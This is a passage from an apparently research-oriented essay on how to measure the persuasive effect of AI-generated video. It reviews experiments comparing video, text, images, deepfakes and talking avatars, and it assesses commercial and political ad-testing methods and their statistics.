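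The videos also have to come from varied prompts. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) analysed 100 videos that researchers made with Sora 2 in one week of November 2025, all from the single word "Depression". This is a good way to learn what the model associates with a word, but a campaign would write many different prompts. Suppose that differences between prompts account for 3 of the 4 units of variance in τ², and differences between videos from the same prompt account for the other 1. Forty videos from one prompt would then leave a standard error of at least 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 for forty videos from forty prompts.

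Researchers can reduce τ by making the videos more alike. Judd and colleagues give the example of face researchers who edit out facial hair, and warn that the results then apply only to faces edited in that way. Screening also narrows what the results apply to. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), researchers generated videos with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, screened them for realism and paired them with human-made footage of similar scenes. They tried out 58 videos on 100 people and kept 42. The final set can represent realistic generated videos on those topics, but not the three generators' output as a whole.

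### How many people to ask

Before recruiting anyone, a researcher has to choose the smallest effect worth detecting, δ (delta). The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²(1 − ρ²)/δ².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size δ. ρ (rho) is the correlation between people's attitudes before and after the video. If σ is 25, δ is 2 and the study doesn't measure attitudes before the video, each group needs about 2,450 people. If it does measure them and ρ is 0.8, the earlier attitudes predict 64% of the variance in the later ones, and each group needs only about 880 people. The earlier figure of 4,800 people per group for a 1-point effect left out the 0.84, so a study of that size would have only a 50% chance of detecting a true 1-point effect. An 80% chance requires 9,800 people per group.

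This formula allows for chance differences between people but not between videos. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 2 points for a generator, the standard error must be at most 2/2.8, or 0.71 points. If τ is 2, seven videos can't achieve that with any number of people, and eight would require more than 120,000 people per group. With forty videos, about 3,050 people per group are enough, or about 1,100 with the earlier attitude measure. When videos cost almost nothing to generate, it makes more sense to use more of them than to pay for more participants.

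Asking about the levy both before and after the video may distort the answers, as mentioned earlier. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found little sign of this in six studies. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a much larger test on 13,163 Americans and found that repeating questions made effects slightly smaller. They still recommend repeated questions in most cases because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias, even in short surveys where the two questions come close together. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that this gain depends on the extra question not driving participants away.

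It is riskier to show the same person both the generated video and the placebo and ask about the levy after each, because the effect of whichever came first can carry over. Liu and Zhang (2026) analyze this problem in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. Suppose the generated video raises support by 4 points, and 3 of those remain when people who saw it first then watch the placebo. The first round of answers shows the correct difference of 4 points. The second shows only 1 point, because the people now watching the placebo are still 3 points more supportive than they would have been. Averaging the two rounds gives 2.5 points.

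Liu and Zhang also show that the usual statistical test for carryover often misses it, so a study that passes the test may still have carryover. They endorse these designs when researchers have good reason to expect equal carryover in both orders. That is hard to argue when comparing a persuasive video with a placebo, because a persuasive video is meant to have a lasting effect. One way to avoid this problem is to show each person one video on each of several unrelated issues.

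### Keeping the best of many

The average video's effect is the right measure if people post whatever the generator gives them, but a careful campaign would make many videos and use the best. If true effects follow a bell curve, the best of ten videos is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean effect of 2 points and a standard deviation (τ) of 2 points, that is about 5 points. The best of a hundred would average about 7 points, only 2 more than the best of ten.

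To get this benefit, the campaign has to identify the best video, and it probably can't do that just by watching them. Hewitt et al. had assistants code the advertisements for tone, emotion, messenger, production quality and other features, and almost none of these predicted persuasiveness consistently across elections. The campaign therefore has to test the videos on people. Hewitt et al. assumed in their simulations that producing an advertisement costs $15,000 and testing it costs $2.50 per person. At that testing price, showing ten generated videos to 500 people each would cost $12,500, less than making one conventional advertisement.

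The test tends to overstate the winner's advantage, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. A video can come first because it is good or because it happened to get sympathetic viewers, and the winner has usually had some luck. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) explains that people are more likely to choose an option when they have overestimated it. Suppose the campaign tests ten videos on 100 people each, with σ = 25 and τ = 2. The winner will appear about 4.9 points better than the average video, but its true advantage will be only about 1.9. Even if all ten videos were equally persuasive, the winner would appear almost 4 points better than average.

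The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new people, with a new control group. Chance differences among the original viewers don't affect the new test, so the second result is an unbiased estimate of that video's effect. Researchers should report the second result alone, because averaging it with the first brings back part of the bias. A retest shows how effective the campaign's chosen video is, but not whether it was the best of the ten.

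Researchers can also use statistical corrections, which don't need new participants. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared several in simulations. When the options were similar, the best at reducing bias was cross-fitting, which picks the winner with one part of the sample, measures it with another, and then swaps the parts. When the differences were large, the uncorrected result did best. Researchers seldom know beforehand which case applies, and new participants are cheap enough that a retest seems safer.

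Generated and human-made content should go through the same amount of selection before being compared. The best of ten generated videos will often beat a single human-made one even if the generator is no better on average. Selection can also favor the human-made side. The human-made advertisements in the Ipsos test came from major brands, whose agencies had presumably rejected weaker ideas before filming.

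### Prompts, editing and discarded videos

The result also depends on who uses the generator. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists and laypeople used the same image generator, Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, and chose from four variants for each prompt. The artists' results were better on average. The researchers fixed the generator's starting random numbers, so identical prompts gave identical images and any difference came from the prompts and the choices. Persuasion studies would benefit from testing both a novice with one attempt and an expert with a fixed number of hours and attempts. The novice's results would be closer to casual use, and the expert's would be closer to what an organised campaign could achieve.

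If someone trims the flood video, adds music and corrects the captions, the test measures the editor's work as well as the generator's. Ipsos allowed no human editing after generation, but people still chose among several versions, and some advertisements needed multiple attempts before one seemed good enough. Researchers can measure the effect of editing by randomly assigning viewers to the raw or the edited version.

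Refusals can also distort the sample. *Text-to-Image Generation for Vocabulary Learning Using the Keyword Method* (2025) reports that providers' content restrictions blocked some of the images requested for several prompts. In a persuasion test, the missing videos may be the most inflammatory ones, which could also be the most effective. Suppose a generator refuses 10 of 40 requests and the 30 videos it produces have an average effect of 4 points. The average per request is 3 points if a refusal leaves the user with nothing, but it may be higher if the user can reword the request or switch to another generator. When comparing two generators, researchers should report refusal rates alongside the effects, and also compare the videos from prompts that both accepted. A developer can also test a version that does not refuse, as OpenAI did when it tested Sora 2's filters.

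Readers can judge all this only if researchers report it. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) introduced GUIDE-LLM, under which researchers report the exact prompts, the model version, the date of access, the settings and the number of runs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, adds the process for designing prompts and the limits on resources. Researchers can easily apply both to video. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) recommends archiving the generated stimuli with the prompts.

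Researchers should make some of these decisions before generating the first video. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that they commit in advance to a model version, random seeds and a limit on retries. Without such a limit, someone who expects the generator to do well can keep trying until it does. The published record should account for every request. For the flood levy, it might show that researchers made 120 requests, the generator refused 12, the researchers rejected 68 videos for visible faults, and viewers saw the other 40. Readers would then know that the average effect covers only the third of requests that produced a video the researchers accepted.

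## Experiments comparing text, images, audio and video

The group campaigning for the flood levy could print a leaflet, so a generated video only helps if it persuades residents more than the same argument in writing. In most experiments that compare formats, video has been slightly more persuasive than text or no more persuasive. The clearest exception is talking avatars, which influenced people's choices between products when a text chatbot did not.

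### Human-made video and transcripts

The largest of these experiments predate today's video generators. In spring 2021, Wittenberg and colleagues tested 48 professionally made political advertisements and 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about Covid-19 on a total of 7,609 Americans. They assigned each participant three or four messages on different topics and randomly chose, for each message, whether the participant would watch the video, read a transcript or receive nothing. The transcripts included every spoken word and described the important visuals, so both versions contained roughly the same information.

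Participants who received a message rated how sure they were that its events had happened, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free tuition at public colleges. Everyone, including the control group, rated their agreement with the message's main claim, in this case that tuition should be free.

| Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events happened | 0.26 | 0.28 |
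| Agreement with the main claim | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share the message | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Importance of the topic | 0.04 | not asked |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01* | 0.01* |

*Advantage of video over transcript, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a 95% interval that includes zero.*

On the levy scale, where one standard deviation is 25 points, video's advantage would be about 7 points for belief and 2 or 3 points for agreement. As with the stain remover advertisements, people can believe the footage without accepting the message.

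The transcripts also raised agreement compared with no message, by 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the Covid-19 clips. Adding video's advantage over the transcripts gives total effects of about 0.15 and 0.25, so roughly half of video's effect came from something other than the information in the transcript. The experiment did not separate the effects of the faces, the music, the tone of voice and other features of the videos.

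Video's advantage was much the same across messages, and did not vary consistently with participants' age, party or political knowledge. Its largest advantage for agreement on any message was smaller than its smallest advantage for belief. The statistical model slightly exaggerates the similarity between messages, because it pulls each message's estimate towards the average.

A transcript is also dull to read. A campaign using text would write an article or a leaflet, which might persuade better than a description of a video. Wittenberg and colleagues therefore think they probably overestimated video's advantage. They asked their questions immediately after each message, and the advantage may have faded later.

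### Adding pictures to text

A meta-analysis of 12 older studies, with 2,452 participants in total, found no significant persuasive effect from adding images to text. The average correlation was 0.055, or about 0.11 standard deviations. This estimate is as large as video's advantage in the Covid-19 experiment, but much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.27 standard deviations, so the images may have had no effect or helped quite a lot.

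Some kinds of images did have significant effects, including photographs (a correlation of 0.077), images about health (0.105) and positive images (0.185). These results are weak evidence at best, because only 20 effect sizes were split between categories. They don't give much reason to expect a picture of a flooded street to persuade people, since it is a photograph or looks like one, but isn't positive.

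*Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments* (Quadras, Stede and Wachsmuth, 2026) tested AI-generated arguments and images on five controversial topics. One group of participants helped find the best-matching image for each argument. In a second study, people judged the arguments with and without those images. The images seemed to make the arguments more persuasive on some topics, but the second study tested only the best-matching images and measured only perceived persuasiveness.

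### Fabricated scandals

WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. The experiments tested whether a deepfake is more believable than text describing the same invented event, as it should be if people trust footage more than a written account. In one experiment, participants saw a Facebook-like feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained a fictitious scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. The video deceived 42% of its viewers and was no more deceptive than the other formats.

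In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) tested what an amateur could achieve by asking a first-year undergraduate with no special training to make deepfakes of Irish politicians quickly, using tools he could easily find online. They then presented 443 people in Ireland with a fabricated story between two true ones, in text, audio or video. After each story, participants said whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote for them.

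*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of those who read the fabricated story claimed to remember the event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a higher-quality video that the student made with a paid service. If the researchers divided participants evenly between these four versions, each had about 110 people, and the gap between 6% and 14% is about nine people.

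The effects on voting were less consistent. The deepfakes of Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, had no effect on voting intentions. For Simon Harris, then a government minister or prime minister, Hedrih reports a drop of 23% for the paid-service video and 31% for audio alone, whereas Murphy and colleagues report that the largest drop from deepfake video was 20%. With either video figure, adding video to the audio did not clearly increase the effect. Murphy and colleagues concluded that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text.

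A larger study from the same university did not reproduce the difference in false memories. In the study, which The Journal reported in *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories*, more than 2,000 people watched or read a damaging invented story about housing. About 23% of those who watched the deepfake claimed to remember the story, compared with 22% of those who read it. Intention to vote for the politician fell by 4% after the video and by 13% after the text. Once participants knew there was a fake, readers were slightly better than viewers at identifying it (83% against 78%), so difficulty of detection does not explain the text's larger effect. The deepfakes date from January 2025 at the latest, because Simon Harris was still prime minister when The Journal published its report.

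*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared text, AI-generated still images and real video taken out of context. Its 982 American participants read mocked-up news articles about two invented events, a missile strike on the missing airliner MH370 and a peace deal between the presidents of Russia and Ukraine. For MH370, the three formats were equally credible. For Ukraine, the real video was more credible than the text and made people more willing to engage with the article. The AI images rarely did better than text or real video, and participants' emotions did not differ by format on either topic. The data date from December 2023, so they are weak evidence about images from current generators.

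*How persuasive are political cheapfakes* (2024) tested simple manipulation of real footage in two online experiments with 874 and 733 people. It reports that edited videos were no more credible than false text or images, and that richer formats did not increase the damage to the targeted politician. The fakes did mislead people when other users appeared to endorse them.

Several of these studies focus on credibility, which *Beyond Credibility* (2025) criticises for overlooking false beliefs and changes in attitude. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in two countries with a result similar to that of the bribery deepfake. Participants found altered videos much less believable than genuine ones but still thought worse of the politicians.

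Most of these samples are also too small to detect an advantage like the one Wittenberg and colleagues found. Reliably detecting an advantage of 0.08 standard deviations, or 2 points on the levy scale, takes about 2,450 people per format. With 110 people per format, the difference would have to be about 0.38 standard deviations to be detected reliably. Hameleers and van der Meer had roughly 220 people per format if their groups were equal, enough to detect a difference of about 0.27. Their results make a large general advantage for video unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

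### AI video and long text

*Let's Get Reel*, from September 2026, found that an AI-generated video about foreign policy had effects on feelings and policy preferences that were statistically indistinguishable from those of a long text, and marginally weaker than those of the long text with AI-generated images. The researchers had expected the video to arouse the strongest feelings and change policy preferences the most.

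This result is useful to the levy campaign because adding a few generated pictures to a well-written leaflet takes less work than making a film. But the researchers tested only one video, so the marginal difference is not a reason to think that pictures are more persuasive than video in general.

### Talking avatars

A person can talk with an avatar, so it is more like a chatbot than a film. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk with one of four avatars, type to a text chatbot or have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Google's Nano Banana generated their slightly cartoonish pictures, and ElevenLabs provided the live speech. The avatars and the text chatbot all had the same facts about packaging and its environmental impact, and participants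 had to converse with them for at least five minutes.

Before and after, participants chose between two products in each of four pairs, such as two shampoos at the same price with different amounts of packaging. Their score was the number of times they chose the product with less packaging, from 0 to 4.

| Condition | Average change in score | Adjusted difference from no conversation |
|---|---|---|
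| Greta Thunberg avatar | +1.07 | 0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) |
| Beluga avatar | +1.00 | 0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) |
| Emma Watson avatar | +0.89 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) |
| Unnamed woman avatar | +0.94 | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) |
| No conversation | +0.57 | – |

*Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The adjustment accounts for starting scores and participants' characteristics.*

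People who talked to nobody still improved by more than half a choice, presumably because answering questions about the environment reminded them of it. Without that group for comparison, the chatbot would have looked effective. All four avatars improved choices by 0.40 to 0.60 more than the chatbot did, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Finding this advantage with all four avatars is stronger evidence than finding it with one.

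The fairest comparison is between the chatbot and the avatar of an unnamed woman, since both had similar instructions and neither had a famous or unusual identity. The avatar's advantage was 0.40 choices, which could have come from its face, its synthetic voice or the spoken exchange, all of which the chatbot lacked. Testing a voice without a face, or a face with typed replies, would help to separate these effects. OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o's voice don't help here, since they did not compare speech with text.

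The chatbot's lack of effect is also odd, because the chatbots in the study of expert persuaders moved people by about 13 points. One likely reason is that this chatbot was instructed to hold a neutral, everyday conversation, not to win an argument. The avatars' advantage over it therefore does not show that they would be more persuasive than a chatbot instructed to persuade.

Participants chose a shampoo on a screen and did not buy anything. After a conversation about packaging, some may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted, and a talking character may have made them more willing to give it. The other outcomes offer some support for this explanation. None of the avatars increased the share of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause, their willingness to share climate information or their support for climate policies. Only the beluga significantly improved general environmental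 attitudes compared with no conversation.

About two months later, 287 participants, half of the original sample, took the test again. Those assigned to the beluga scored 0.66 choices higher than those who had had no conversation, while the other avatars' advantages were no longer significant. But the beluga did not significantly outperform the other avatars, so there is no good evidence that a whale avatar has a more lasting effect than a human one. Because participants could repeat their assigned conversation in August 2026, between the two tests, the later scores can't show how long the effect of one conversation lasts.

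*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) did include a voice without a face. Its 92 participants spent about seven minutes with either a neutral voice chatbot or an AI version of their older selves, presented as text, voice or a photorealistic avatar. All three versions made people feel more connected to their future than the neutral chatbot did, with no significant differences between formats. But with about 23 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, of around 0.8 standard deviations, so it is too small to contradict the avatar experiment.

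A warmer manner may not explain the avatars' success. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which high-quality, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. An avatar's voice might still make it more persuasive in other ways, such as by holding people's attention.

### Topic and prior opinion

Hameleers and van der Meer suggest that out-of-context video works best on polarising issues. The war in Ukraine had also produced plenty of real footage, which could make a clip seem plausible, whereas few people would expect footage of a missile hitting MH370. Two topics are too few to tell whether the difference came from polarisation, the available footage or something specific to the chosen clip.

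Wittenberg and colleagues tested 72 messages and found much less variation. Video's advantage was similar for political and non-political messages about Covid-19, and for Democrats and Republicans. Topic and prior opinion can still matter. In the Warren experiments, people were more likely to doubt a scandal about their own party, whatever the evidence. But a topic can change how well a message works without changing how much video adds to it. Suppose a text story lowers one politician's support by 10 points and doesn't affect another's, while a video of the story lowers their support by 12 points and 2 points. Video adds 2 points to the effect in both cases.

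The avatars and the chatbot discussed the same products and packaging, so the topic cannot explain why the avatars did better. It might explain why they did not also do better on climate policy, since people probably have firmer opinions about that than about products like soap.

### The amount of information

All three long versions in *Let's Get Reel* were more persuasive than the short text, so the amount of information may have mattered more than the format, as it did in the debates between chatbots and human experts. Differences in text length could therefore explain why video seems more persuasive in some studies than in others.

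The experiment had no short video, so it didn't test whether video has an advantage over text when there is little time to say anything, as is usual on social media. A better design would include short and long versions of both formats. If the short video beat the short text by 4 points but the long video had no lead over the long text, video would be a substitute for detail. If video won by 2 points at both lengths, it would have a small advantage regardless of length.

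Information isn't the whole explanation, because the videos in 2021 beat transcripts that contained nearly all the same information. It also seems unlikely to explain the avatars' results, because Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn told every version to mention one comparison between packages when relevant, and otherwise to give figures only on request. Still, people speak faster than they type, so five minutes of speech may have conveyed more information. Counting the facts and arguments in each conversation would be an easy way to check.

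Conversations also make it harder to keep the content the same, a problem that recorded videos avoid. Researchers can give a chatbot and an avatar identical instructions, but the format may change what participants say, and so how the AI replies. In the study of future selves, people who typed talked mostly about their careers, while those who spoke were more inclined to reflect on their lives.

### Forced attention

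Survey participants have to look at whatever the researcher shows them. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, 7,982 people agreed to take part, but only 4,629 passed checks confirming that they could watch video. Participants also had to answer questions about a test clip to prove that they had watched and listened to it. This is a sensible way to measure a video's effect on someone who watches it, but it removes any advantage video may have in getting people to stop scrolling.

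That advantage could be much larger than the difference in persuasion. On the levy scale, the political advertisements moved people by about 1.75 points as transcripts and 3.75 points as videos. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 residents come across each version while scrolling, and 100 stop for the text and 300 for the video. The text would produce a total change of 175 points and the video 1,125. Video would be more than six times as effective as text, compared with about twice as effective in the survey. But a video that takes 30 seconds to make its point could just as easily lose viewers whom a headline would have reached.

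The existing evidence does not show such a large advantage for video. In *Let's Get Reel*, people were no more attentive to the video than to the short text, although survey participants have a reason to pay attention to both. The Warren experiments placed the scandal in a news feed, which is closer to ordinary browsing, and the deepfake was still no more deceptive than the other formats.

Surveys may underestimate how persuasive video is because they force participants to pay attention. Nearly all of them do this, however, so it does not explain why their results disagree. The avatar experiment also forced attention, by setting a five-minute minimum. In ordinary life, many people would close the window when an avatar started talking to them about shampoo.

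Researchers could measure attention and persuasion together by letting people scroll freely through a mock feed containing a post about the levy, randomly assigned to be text, a picture or a video. They should then compare everyone assigned to each format, including those who scrolled past. Comparing only those who stopped would undo the randomisation, because residents who stop for a long text about flood defences are probably more interested in the subject than those who stop for a video of a flooded street.

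## Ad testing with survey panels

Market research firms already run tests similar to that mock feed. They show an advertisement to a survey sample before release to predict its effect, so a developer that wanted to test generated video could buy much of the method from them. But these tests predict whether an ad will sell a brand, and the firms report the results as scores that outsiders can't break down. Political campaigns use a simpler test with a control group, which suits a safety evaluation better.

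### How an ad test works

Creative|Spark, the service Ipsos and Syracuse University used to compare human-made and generated ads, is a typical commercial test. According to Ipsos' *Creative|Spark* (2023), people see the ad among other material, for instance in a social media feed, and the test measures their choice of brand before and after. It also checks whether they remember the ad and which brand it was for. Watson (2026) explains in *From Noise to Noteworthy* that an ad has to be linked to the brand to work, so a memorable car ad is worth little if viewers think it was for a rival. Ipsos then compares the scores with those of earlier ads, whose average it calls the norm. *Misfits and the Machine* (Livadic, 2025), an earlier study of AI in advertising, reports samples of 150 viewers for individual ads.

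Ad tests can collect ratings, such as how entertaining an ad is, and can also measure lift, the difference between people who saw the ad and a control group. Some commercial scores fall between the two. Pechmann and Andrews describe a test by the firm ARSgroup, which invites 400 to 1,000 people to judge a television pilot. Participants choose the brands they would like to win in a raffle, watch the programme with ads in it, and choose again for a second raffle. If 18% choose the advertised coffee before the programme and 23% after it, the raw score is 5.

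Having people choose real products is better than asking what they might buy. But people who have just won the coffee may pick another brand for variety. A control group watching the same programme without the coffee ad would show how much choices change anyway.

The US government's anti-drug campaign used a control group to test its ads. For each ad aimed at teenagers, 300 teenagers watched it twice and another 300 did not see it, and researchers compared the two groups' beliefs about drugs and intentions to use them. They recommended an ad if it significantly improved any belief or intention in the whole sample or a subgroup, and rejected it if it made one worse. Pechmann and Andrews point out that the researchers did not correct for making so many comparisons. With twenty independent comparisons, an ad with no effect would have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result in its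 favour.

The teenagers had to watch the ad on its own (forced viewing). Ipsos instead shows ads among other content (distracted viewing), so its scores also depend on whether people notice the ad. A safety evaluator needs both kinds of result, because a video that people scroll past in a survey may get their full attention when a friend sends it.

### Checking scores against sales

The most convincing check on an ad test is a split-cable experiment, in which different households receive different television ads and researchers record what they buy. *How TV-Advertising Works* (Lodish et al., 1995) analyses 389 such experiments. *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project* (Haley and Baldinger) describes a project, completed in 1990, that used split-cable results to judge ad tests. The project ran five pairs of ads through six kinds of ad test, with 400 to 500 people per pair for each kind of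 test. In each pair, one ad was known to sell 8 to 41% more than the other.

Agreement that an ad was "one of the best" seen recently predicted which ad sold better 93% of the time. Average liking scores were right 87% of the time, as was recall of the brand when people were prompted with only the product type. Some questions about which brand people would buy were less accurate than chance. The liking result surprised the industry, which had generally believed that ads were meant to sell and that it hardly mattered whether people liked them.

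These percentages are less reliable than they look. The 93% represents 14 correct answers out of 15, but those 15 came from three tests of the same five pairs. A useless measure has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five pairs right, and the project tried about 35 measures, so in each kind of test, roughly one should have got a perfect score by luck. The project also left out pairs that sold equally well, which Haley and Baldinger thought were more common.

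*Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* gives a less favourable estimate. Ad tests identified the better of two ads 59% of the time, compared with 55% for expert judgement and 50% for guessing. However, the study measured whether people remembered the ad the next day, not whether they bought anything.

Ipsos cites more than 1,000 comparisons of its scores with sales. It uses marketing mix models, which estimate how much of a change in sales came from advertising rather than other causes, such as price. Because nobody assigns the advertising at random, an error in the model can look like an effect of the ad. Ipsos says its top-scoring ads have a 44% higher sales lift. Its chart gives sales impacts of 77, 101 and 121 for ads with low, average and high scores, so the 44 appears to be the gap in index points between the top and bottom groups. The top group's sales impact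 is about 20% higher than the average group's. Group averages also don't show how often a high-scoring ad sells badly.

### What a proprietary index hides

The Creative Effect Index, Ipsos's score for short-term sales, combines "brand attention" (whether people remember the ad and its brand) with "behaviour change" (whether they become more likely to choose the brand). In Livadic's example, a Heinz ketchup ad scored 120 for attention, 150 for behaviour change and 180 overall. This is consistent with multiplying the two scores (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8).

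An ad can therefore score highly by being memorable, changing choices or doing some of each. If one ad scores 120 for attention and 100 for behaviour change, and another scores 100 and 120, both get an overall score of 120, although only the second changed choices more than the average ad. Outsiders also can't convert the index into percentage points of people who changed their minds, because it is relative to a database they can't see.

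ARSgroup also does not disclose how it adjusts the raw score for the brand's market share. Pechmann and Andrews say the adjusted score has a correlation of 0.85 with the share of people who try a new product, but the secrecy prevents independent researchers from replicating such results. According to Marketing Dictionary's *Copy Testing*, the score still became an industry standard once Procter & Gamble accepted it.

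### The Ipsos and Syracuse University study

In May 2026, Ipsos and Syracuse published a comparison of ten human-made ads with ten that Sora 2 made from briefs that Gemini reconstructed. The ten brands included Cheerios, Fiat, Visa and the pet shop Chewy. The sample was 3,000 Americans, or 150 per ad if Ipsos divided them evenly.

The human-made ads scored 14% higher than the generated ones on the Creative Effect Index and 17% higher on the Equity Effect Index, which is meant to predict a brand's long-term strength. Viewers' ratings were closer. For example, 55% found the human-made ads entertaining, compared with 48% for the generated ads, and 56% found the human-made ads eye-catching, compared with 52% for the generated ads.

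Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) reports that the human-made ads scored 11 points above the benchmark for short-term sales and the generated ads scored 5 points below it. If the benchmark is 100, the human-made ads scored 17% higher than the generated ads, which matches Ipsos's long-term figure rather than its short-term one.

The two accounts also disagree about detection. Ipsos reports that 25% of people who saw a generated ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it. The university reports 13%, and says the same share suspected the human-made ads. The comparison with human-made ads is more informative than the gap between the two figures, because if people suspect human-made ads just as often, even 25% would not show that they can tell the difference.

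Ten pairs of ads is a small sample for a general claim about generated advertising. If the gap between the human-made and generated ad varied across brands with a standard deviation of 15 index points, the 95% confidence interval on an average gap of 14 points would run from about 3 to 25. With a standard deviation of 25, it would run from −4 to 32, which includes zero. The gap probably did vary a lot, since both Cheerios ads ranked near the top of the Ipsos database, while Chewy's human-made ad was the best of the twenty and its generated ad was average.

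Ipsos concludes that AI does well with simple ads about a product's function and struggles with stories and emotion. That is plausible, but Ipsos drew this conclusion after seeing the results of a handful of ads. A proper test would compare many functional and many emotional AI-generated ads for the same brands.

Some viewers may also have seen the human-made ads years earlier, since they came from real campaigns. According to the university, the ads date from before 2021, to rule out any use of AI, though this can't be true of an ad for Ray-Ban Meta glasses, because Facebook only took the name Meta in October 2021. Earlier exposure could make the ads and their brands easier to remember, and since being remembered raises an ad's index score, this could explain part of the gap. It could also work against the human-made ads, because people whom a campaign has already won over have less room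 to change their choice. Ads that agencies finished but never broadcast would avoid both problems.

The ban on editing the generated ads probably widened the gap, since a real advertiser would fix a clumsy cut or replace a dull soundtrack. But Gemini worked from a finished professional ad, so the generated version reused its strategy. The Cheerios brief, for instance, already contained the idea of keeping your heart healthy for the people who need you. The study therefore compares how Sora 2, a model from September 2025, and a professional team executed the same strategy.

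Livadic's earlier study found a larger gap, with ads made mainly by people scoring 38% higher on the short-term index than ads made mainly by AI. But the ads were for different brands, and one of the AI-led ads was an Oreo commercial that the company had not commissioned. The smaller gap in 2026 could come from better generators or from comparing ads for the same brand.

Ipsos sells ad tests and advises marketers to invest in tools for getting audience feedback. A finding that generated ads are cheap and plausible but often weaker gives advertisers a reason to buy more tests. MediaScience, which offers a platform for making AI ads, has a stake in the opposite result. It found no statistically significant difference between a generated Coca-Cola ad and the original. With only one pair of ads, this could mean the two were equally good or the test was too small to detect a difference. An academic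 study summarised in NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* found that fully generated ads outperformed human-made ones.

### Political ads and control groups

Political campaigns usually want to know how many votes an ad will win, so their tests come closer to measuring persuasive effect. For *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck repeated one experiment in 29 separate weeks between March 2016 and that year's US presidential election. The polling firm YouGov supplied 1,000 or 2,000 people each time, and the researchers randomly assigned them to watch either campaign ads or a placebo ad for car insurance.

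Across 59 experiments with 49 ads and 34,000 people, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Voting intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect may have been zero. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. The ads' effects varied no more than chance could produce.

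The largest positive estimate for any ad was 0.43 (corrected from 0.5 in the *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*), almost nine times the average effect. Someone who had tested only that ad, in that week, could have published the result as proof of a powerful message. A single striking result for a generated video may be misleading in the same way.

Hewitt et al. analysed 617 video ads that supported Democrats or attacked Republicans. Campaigns had commissioned experiments testing the ads from the company Swayable. Hewitt et al. included every experiment that met their criteria, so neither the campaigns nor the researchers could leave out disappointing results.

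The average video raised voting intention by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the down-ballot races of 2020 and by 0.8 points in that year's presidential race. The 2018 figure is the least reliable, because people who saw the placebo that year were more likely to skip questions or answer "no opinion". The smaller effect in the presidential race makes sense, since most voters already had firm views about Donald Trump. So a generated video about an obscure levy could have a larger effect than a presidential ad without being better made.

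The two studies seem to disagree about how much ads differ, since Hewitt et al. found real differences of about half the average effect. But the average effect is small, so weekly samples of 1,000 or 2,000 people could easily miss differences of that size. In a presidential race, an ad one standard deviation better than average would move voting intention by 1.1 points instead of 0.8, which would matter to a campaign with millions of viewers.

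Campaigns can't easily tell in advance which ads will be especially persuasive. Hewitt et al. checked 39 possible links between an ad's features and its effect, and only one held up in every election where they could test it: "pushier" ads made people like the candidate more, though they did not reliably win more votes.

Testing ads works better than guessing, but only with large samples. The table shows how often a test would pick the better of two randomly chosen ads. The figures assume that the ads' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the down-ballot races of 2020, and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

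| People per ad | Attitude measured only afterwards | Attitude also measured beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 58% | 62% |
| 500 | 63% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 73% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 91% |

*Chance of picking the better ad. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between answers before and after.*

With 150 people per ad, testing would be only slightly better than tossing a coin, but larger tests can pay for themselves. In simulations by Hewitt et al., campaigns did best when they spent about 10 to 13% of their media budget on making and testing alternative ads. Hewitt et al. assume that each ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion outside the survey, so that the best ad in the test remains the best on television. They know of no direct test of this assumption.

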